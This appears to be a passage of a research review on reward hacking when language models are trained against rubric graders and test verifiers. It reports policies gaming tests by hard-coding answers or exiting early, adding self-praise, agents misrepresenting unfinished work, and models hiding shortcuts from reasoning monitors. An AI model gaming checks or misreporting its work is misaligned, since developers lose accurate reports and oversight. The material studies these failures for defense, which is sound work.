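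Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the similar proportions to a general limit of rubric grading. They may be right, but language models both described and sorted the cases, which could have hidden real differences. In a third of the cases, a criterion combined two requirements and the evaluator checked only one. Splitting such criteria into single requirements looks like an easy improvement, though the study didn't test it.

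### A rubric applied correctly

The same three panel models also compared the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained one. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubrics, but the untrained policy on 78.4% when they didn't.

Without a rubric, the judges rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
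| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a list or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was on errors and other things it should avoid. The facts that belong in an answer about anemia in pregnancy are much easier to list than all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for "avoids" criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a policy can add a disclaimer such as "consult your doctor" to any answer without improving its medical knowledge.

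The 78.4% figure calls for some caution. The models judging without a rubric were instructed to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That standard is sensible, but it is also a second rubric, and it penalizes exactly what this policy had learned to do. No human judges compared the two policies. The preference was also much weaker on HealthBench questions, where the judges without a rubric favored the untrained policy in 407 of 718 decided cases (57%).

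As the policy met more "contains" criteria for a given prompt, its answers included more claims and more false ones, but the share of false claims hardly changed. The larger number of false claims is still worse for a patient who reads the whole answer.

A better evaluator reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. In medicine, overall quality, judged without a rubric, fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

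### Length, position, tone and the evaluator's own style

In recent runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, answers to medical questions became 4.1 times as long with GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator and 2.8 times as long with GPT-OSS-120B. Answers to science questions became 2.4 and 1.6 times as long, respectively. The two runs in each field used the same rubrics, so the difference must come from the evaluators. The growth under the stronger evaluator, GPT-OSS-120B, mostly reflects the rubrics. Among answers to the same prompt, length correlated at 0.53 with meeting "contains" criteria and not at all with meeting "avoids" criteria.

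Position bias, a preference for whichever response comes first or second, is a smaller danger in training than in benchmarks. A policy can't choose where its output appears in a comparison, so it can't learn to exploit the bias. If the order is random, the bias adds noise, which matters when the rollouts are close in quality. Judging each pair in both orders, as Mahmoud and colleagues' panel did, removes most of this noise but requires twice as many judgments.

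A policy can learn a tone. K2's developers admit that their rubrics may favor confident answers, but they give no measurement. Wang and colleagues did measure what happens when an evaluator prefers a certain style, by planting the preference themselves. One judge scored each answer against its rubric. A second judge looked for a particular feature and added 0.5 to the reward if it was there. Because the researchers recorded the two parts separately, they could see when the policy began to chase the bonus. They trained Qwen3-4B this way on instruction following and on health questions, then tested it on IFBench and HealthBench respectively:

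| Training data | Planted preference | Step at which hacking began | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | None | – | 33.3 |
| | Certain words | 116 | 27.3 |
| | A fixed format | 301 | 27.3 |
| | Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | None | – | 47.4 |
| | Phrases of blessing | 68 | 43.2 |
| | Certain words | 91 | 44.4 |
| | Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most damage. Both self-praising policies ended up scoring well below the untrained model's 31.7 and 42.8. In two other runs, one rewarding blessings in instruction following and the other a fixed format in health, the policy never learned to exploit the bonus, probably because it hardly ever produced the rewarded feature by chance.

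The timing of the hacking depended on whether the feature already occurred in good answers. Over the first 60 steps, the favored words and blessings were about as common in successful answers as in failed ones. Self-praise was clearly more common in failed answers, so the reward for real quality suppressed it for a while. Once hacking began, most features spread quickly. The fixed format spread slowly, and Qwen3-4B could produce it only 66% of the time even when directly asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A more capable policy would probably not have this difficulty.

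These experiments show how a policy responds to a bias, but they don't measure how large the biases of real GRMs are. A bonus of 0.5 is large, and blessings are not the same as confidence. Neither Wang and colleagues, who cite the 2024 paper *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, nor Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much an evaluator's preference for its own style adds to a training reward. The risk from this preference should be greatest where one model is both policy and evaluator, as in DeepSeek-V4. Some evaluators also reward text that has no content.

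### How policies game binary verifiers

Policies also game binary verifiers, even though these have no preferences to exploit. In the earlier online shop example, the tests check that "1,200" becomes 1200. A program that looks for that exact string and returns 1200 passes the tests but fails on "1,300". In 2025, OpenAI researchers described a coding model that learned during training to end its program with a success code before all the tests had run.

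A binary verifier can create a stronger incentive for reward hacking than a graded reward does. GRPO gives extra weight to rare successes, including a trick that passes a hard task when every other rollout fails. A sentence of self-praise might add only a few hundredths to a generative reward model's grade, but it can do so on every prompt, whereas a trick that exploits one set of tests may not work on another.

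Developers can also fix exploits more reliably in code tests than in GRMs. Making the test files read-only prevents a policy from passing by editing them in any later rollout, and adding hidden tests prevents it from passing by hard-coding answers to the visible ones. Telling a GRM to ignore self-praise makes it do so more often, but a policy can still learn self-praising wording that raises its score.

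Agents can also misrepresent unfinished work, regardless of which kind of evaluator reads their final message. *why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes models that ignored explicit instructions to revert their work, or kept optimizing after learning that no more was needed. DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning contained rough calculations supporting the conclusion that it might have succeeded, and excuses for results that suggested otherwise.

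### Which failures are easier to detect

When a model games a test, a reviewer can usually find specific evidence, such as a line of code containing the test's input. Slightly excessive praise in a fluent answer is less definite evidence of reward hacking, and the answer may look normal until someone compares it with answers from 300 training steps earlier.

Wang and colleagues tested detection methods on the six runs in which hacking occurred. Two monitors that examined training steps one at a time missed three of the six, all on health questions. Access to the scores didn't help. Their own detector is an agent that compares early and late outputs, hypothesizes what has changed, measures it, and narrows down when the change began. It found all six, and its estimate of the starting point was off by 20 steps on average. General-purpose coding agents with the same logs also found all six, but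 their estimates were off by 33 to 70 steps. Each run had only one planted preference, so detection should be harder in real training, where several biases mix.

Chat benchmarks may also fail to reveal reward hacking. The policy that learned self-praise in instruction-following training scored almost ten points lower on IFBench than the policy trained without the bonus. But it scored higher on Arena-Hard, where a language model is the judge, with 10.5 against 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge gives higher scores to some of the same patterns.

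Omissions in a rubric are the hardest to detect. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the training reward and the panel's reward rose together, and the HealthBench score reached a high level and stayed there. All three measures use a rubric, and a developer who looked only at them would have thought the run was healthy. The problem appeared when the same judges compared the answers without a rubric.

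### What the defenses achieve

*Kimi K2.5* uses alternative rubrics but reports no measurement of how much they help. The rubrics could all miss the same flaw, and if the same GRM applies them, its biases remain.

**Changing the criteria.** Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, measured a related defense. At each training step they leave out a random part of each prompt's rubric. If $m_k$ is 1 for a criterion that stays in and 0 for one that doesn't, the reward is

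$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k\, w_k\, s_k}{\sum_k m_k\, w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the criterion's weight and $s_k$ is 1 if the response meets it. All rollouts for a prompt share the same selection, because otherwise their rewards wouldn't be comparable. The method requires no extra calls to the evaluator.

They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the policy's answers on separate benchmarks every 20 steps. In the medical run without dropout, GPT-4o-mini's score on those answers climbed to 72%, while Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. A judge that was merely stricter would have given lower scores throughout, but its scores wouldn't have fallen as the other judge's rose. The table shows Claude's scores:

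| Training | Best score in 600 steps | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, about half the criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, about half the criteria dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout raised scores by up to seven points late in training, but it slowed the decline without stopping it. In science, the policy still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The continued decline is expected from Yang and colleagues' analysis, because dropout, averaged over many random selections of criteria, pushes the policy in the same direction as the full rubric. It mainly adds noise for responses whose advantage depends on a single criterion, which makes narrow tricks less reliable.

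Randomly dropping criteria gives less protection when some are near-duplicates. If two criteria both reward good organization and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved scores further. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the rollouts did worse than using the plain rubric. This suggests a risk for systems like DR Tulu, which prefers added criteria whose scores vary widely, although it also writes new criteria in response to the policy's undesirable behavior. Motwani and colleagues had better results with a growing rubric, and their policy was still improving after 1,000 steps.

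*RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing rubrics before training starts, on the grounds that defenses used during training leave the defects in place. This addresses a real weakness, given how much Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics left out, and developers could combine it with dropout.

**Checks for false claims of compliance.** K2's developers check for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction, but don't report how much this helps. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, the developers of the AdvancedIF benchmark also saw models write long self-evaluations to fool the evaluator, and proposed criteria against it. Wang and colleagues' results give an idea of how much harm self-praise can do: strongly rewarding it lowered the policy's score by roughly ten points on each benchmark. Because such checks target one known trick, they can't be expected to stop new ones.

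A developer can use a held-out evaluator, one that never influences the reward, to decide when to step in against reward hacking, though it doesn't prevent the hacking itself. Yang and colleagues paid about 20 times as much per input token for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as for GPT-4o-mini, a price that is affordable for occasional checks but not for every rollout. The held-out evaluator should also judge some answers without the rubric, or it will miss the same omissions as the evaluator used for the reward.

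**Human audits.** Mahmoud and colleagues compared their evaluators with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. On a 100-point measure of agreement that weights passes and failures equally, GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 in both fields and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. That gap of four to six points is a poor guide to how differently the two would behave in training. The experts had marked answers from older GPT-4 models, not from a policy that was learning to exploit the evaluator. An audit is more likely to find such exploitation if it samples the current policy's highest-scoring answers, but neither study measured how much such audits help.

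The dropout results support early stopping more strongly than they support dropout. On science tasks, the policy trained on the full rubric peaked at 67.5, ten points above the average late in training with dropout. The peak somewhat overstates the benefit of early stopping because it was identified in hindsight, but a developer with a held-out evaluator could get close to it.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't need a second evaluator. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten answers, and measure how probable the same policy finds those answers without the rubric. If $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token, the gap is

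$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}$$

$\Delta$ starts out negative and moves toward zero as the policy learns to do what the rubric requires unprompted. With GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator, $\Delta$ stopped rising partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, while the training reward gave no signal to stop. In medical runs with three sizes of policy, stopping at the peak of $\Delta$ gave a panel reward at most 0.13% below that of the best possible stopping point, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below when relying on the training reward.

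The benefit there was small because the decline was small. The signal also can't detect what a rubric omits. With GPT-OSS-120B, $\Delta$ kept improving to the last checkpoint, so a developer relying on it would have kept training a policy that the judges without a rubric considered worse than the original.

### Penalizing an agent's written reasoning

A GRM that grades a whole trajectory may also read the reasoning an agent writes before it acts. Lowering the reward when that reasoning mentions a shortcut, such as hard-coding a test's answer, may teach the agent to take shortcuts without mentioning them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training acted on the model's written reasoning. During the run, words associated with hacking became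 61% less frequent, but the share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Over the same period, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. If those features track the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. Most of the drop in vocabulary would then reflect shortcuts being mentioned less often rather than a fall in their number.

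The pressure on the reasoning was probably the cause, since the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout training in a similar run where the reasoning was no longer visible.

Developers who use GRMs to grade agents would do better to base the reward on actions and results and keep the agent's reasoning for monitoring, because the reasoning is then more likely to remain informative. Even unpenalized reasoning is limited evidence, though. *why do models task game* found that reading it was often not enough to explain why a model misrepresented its work, because the model hadn't planned any deception that a reader could find.
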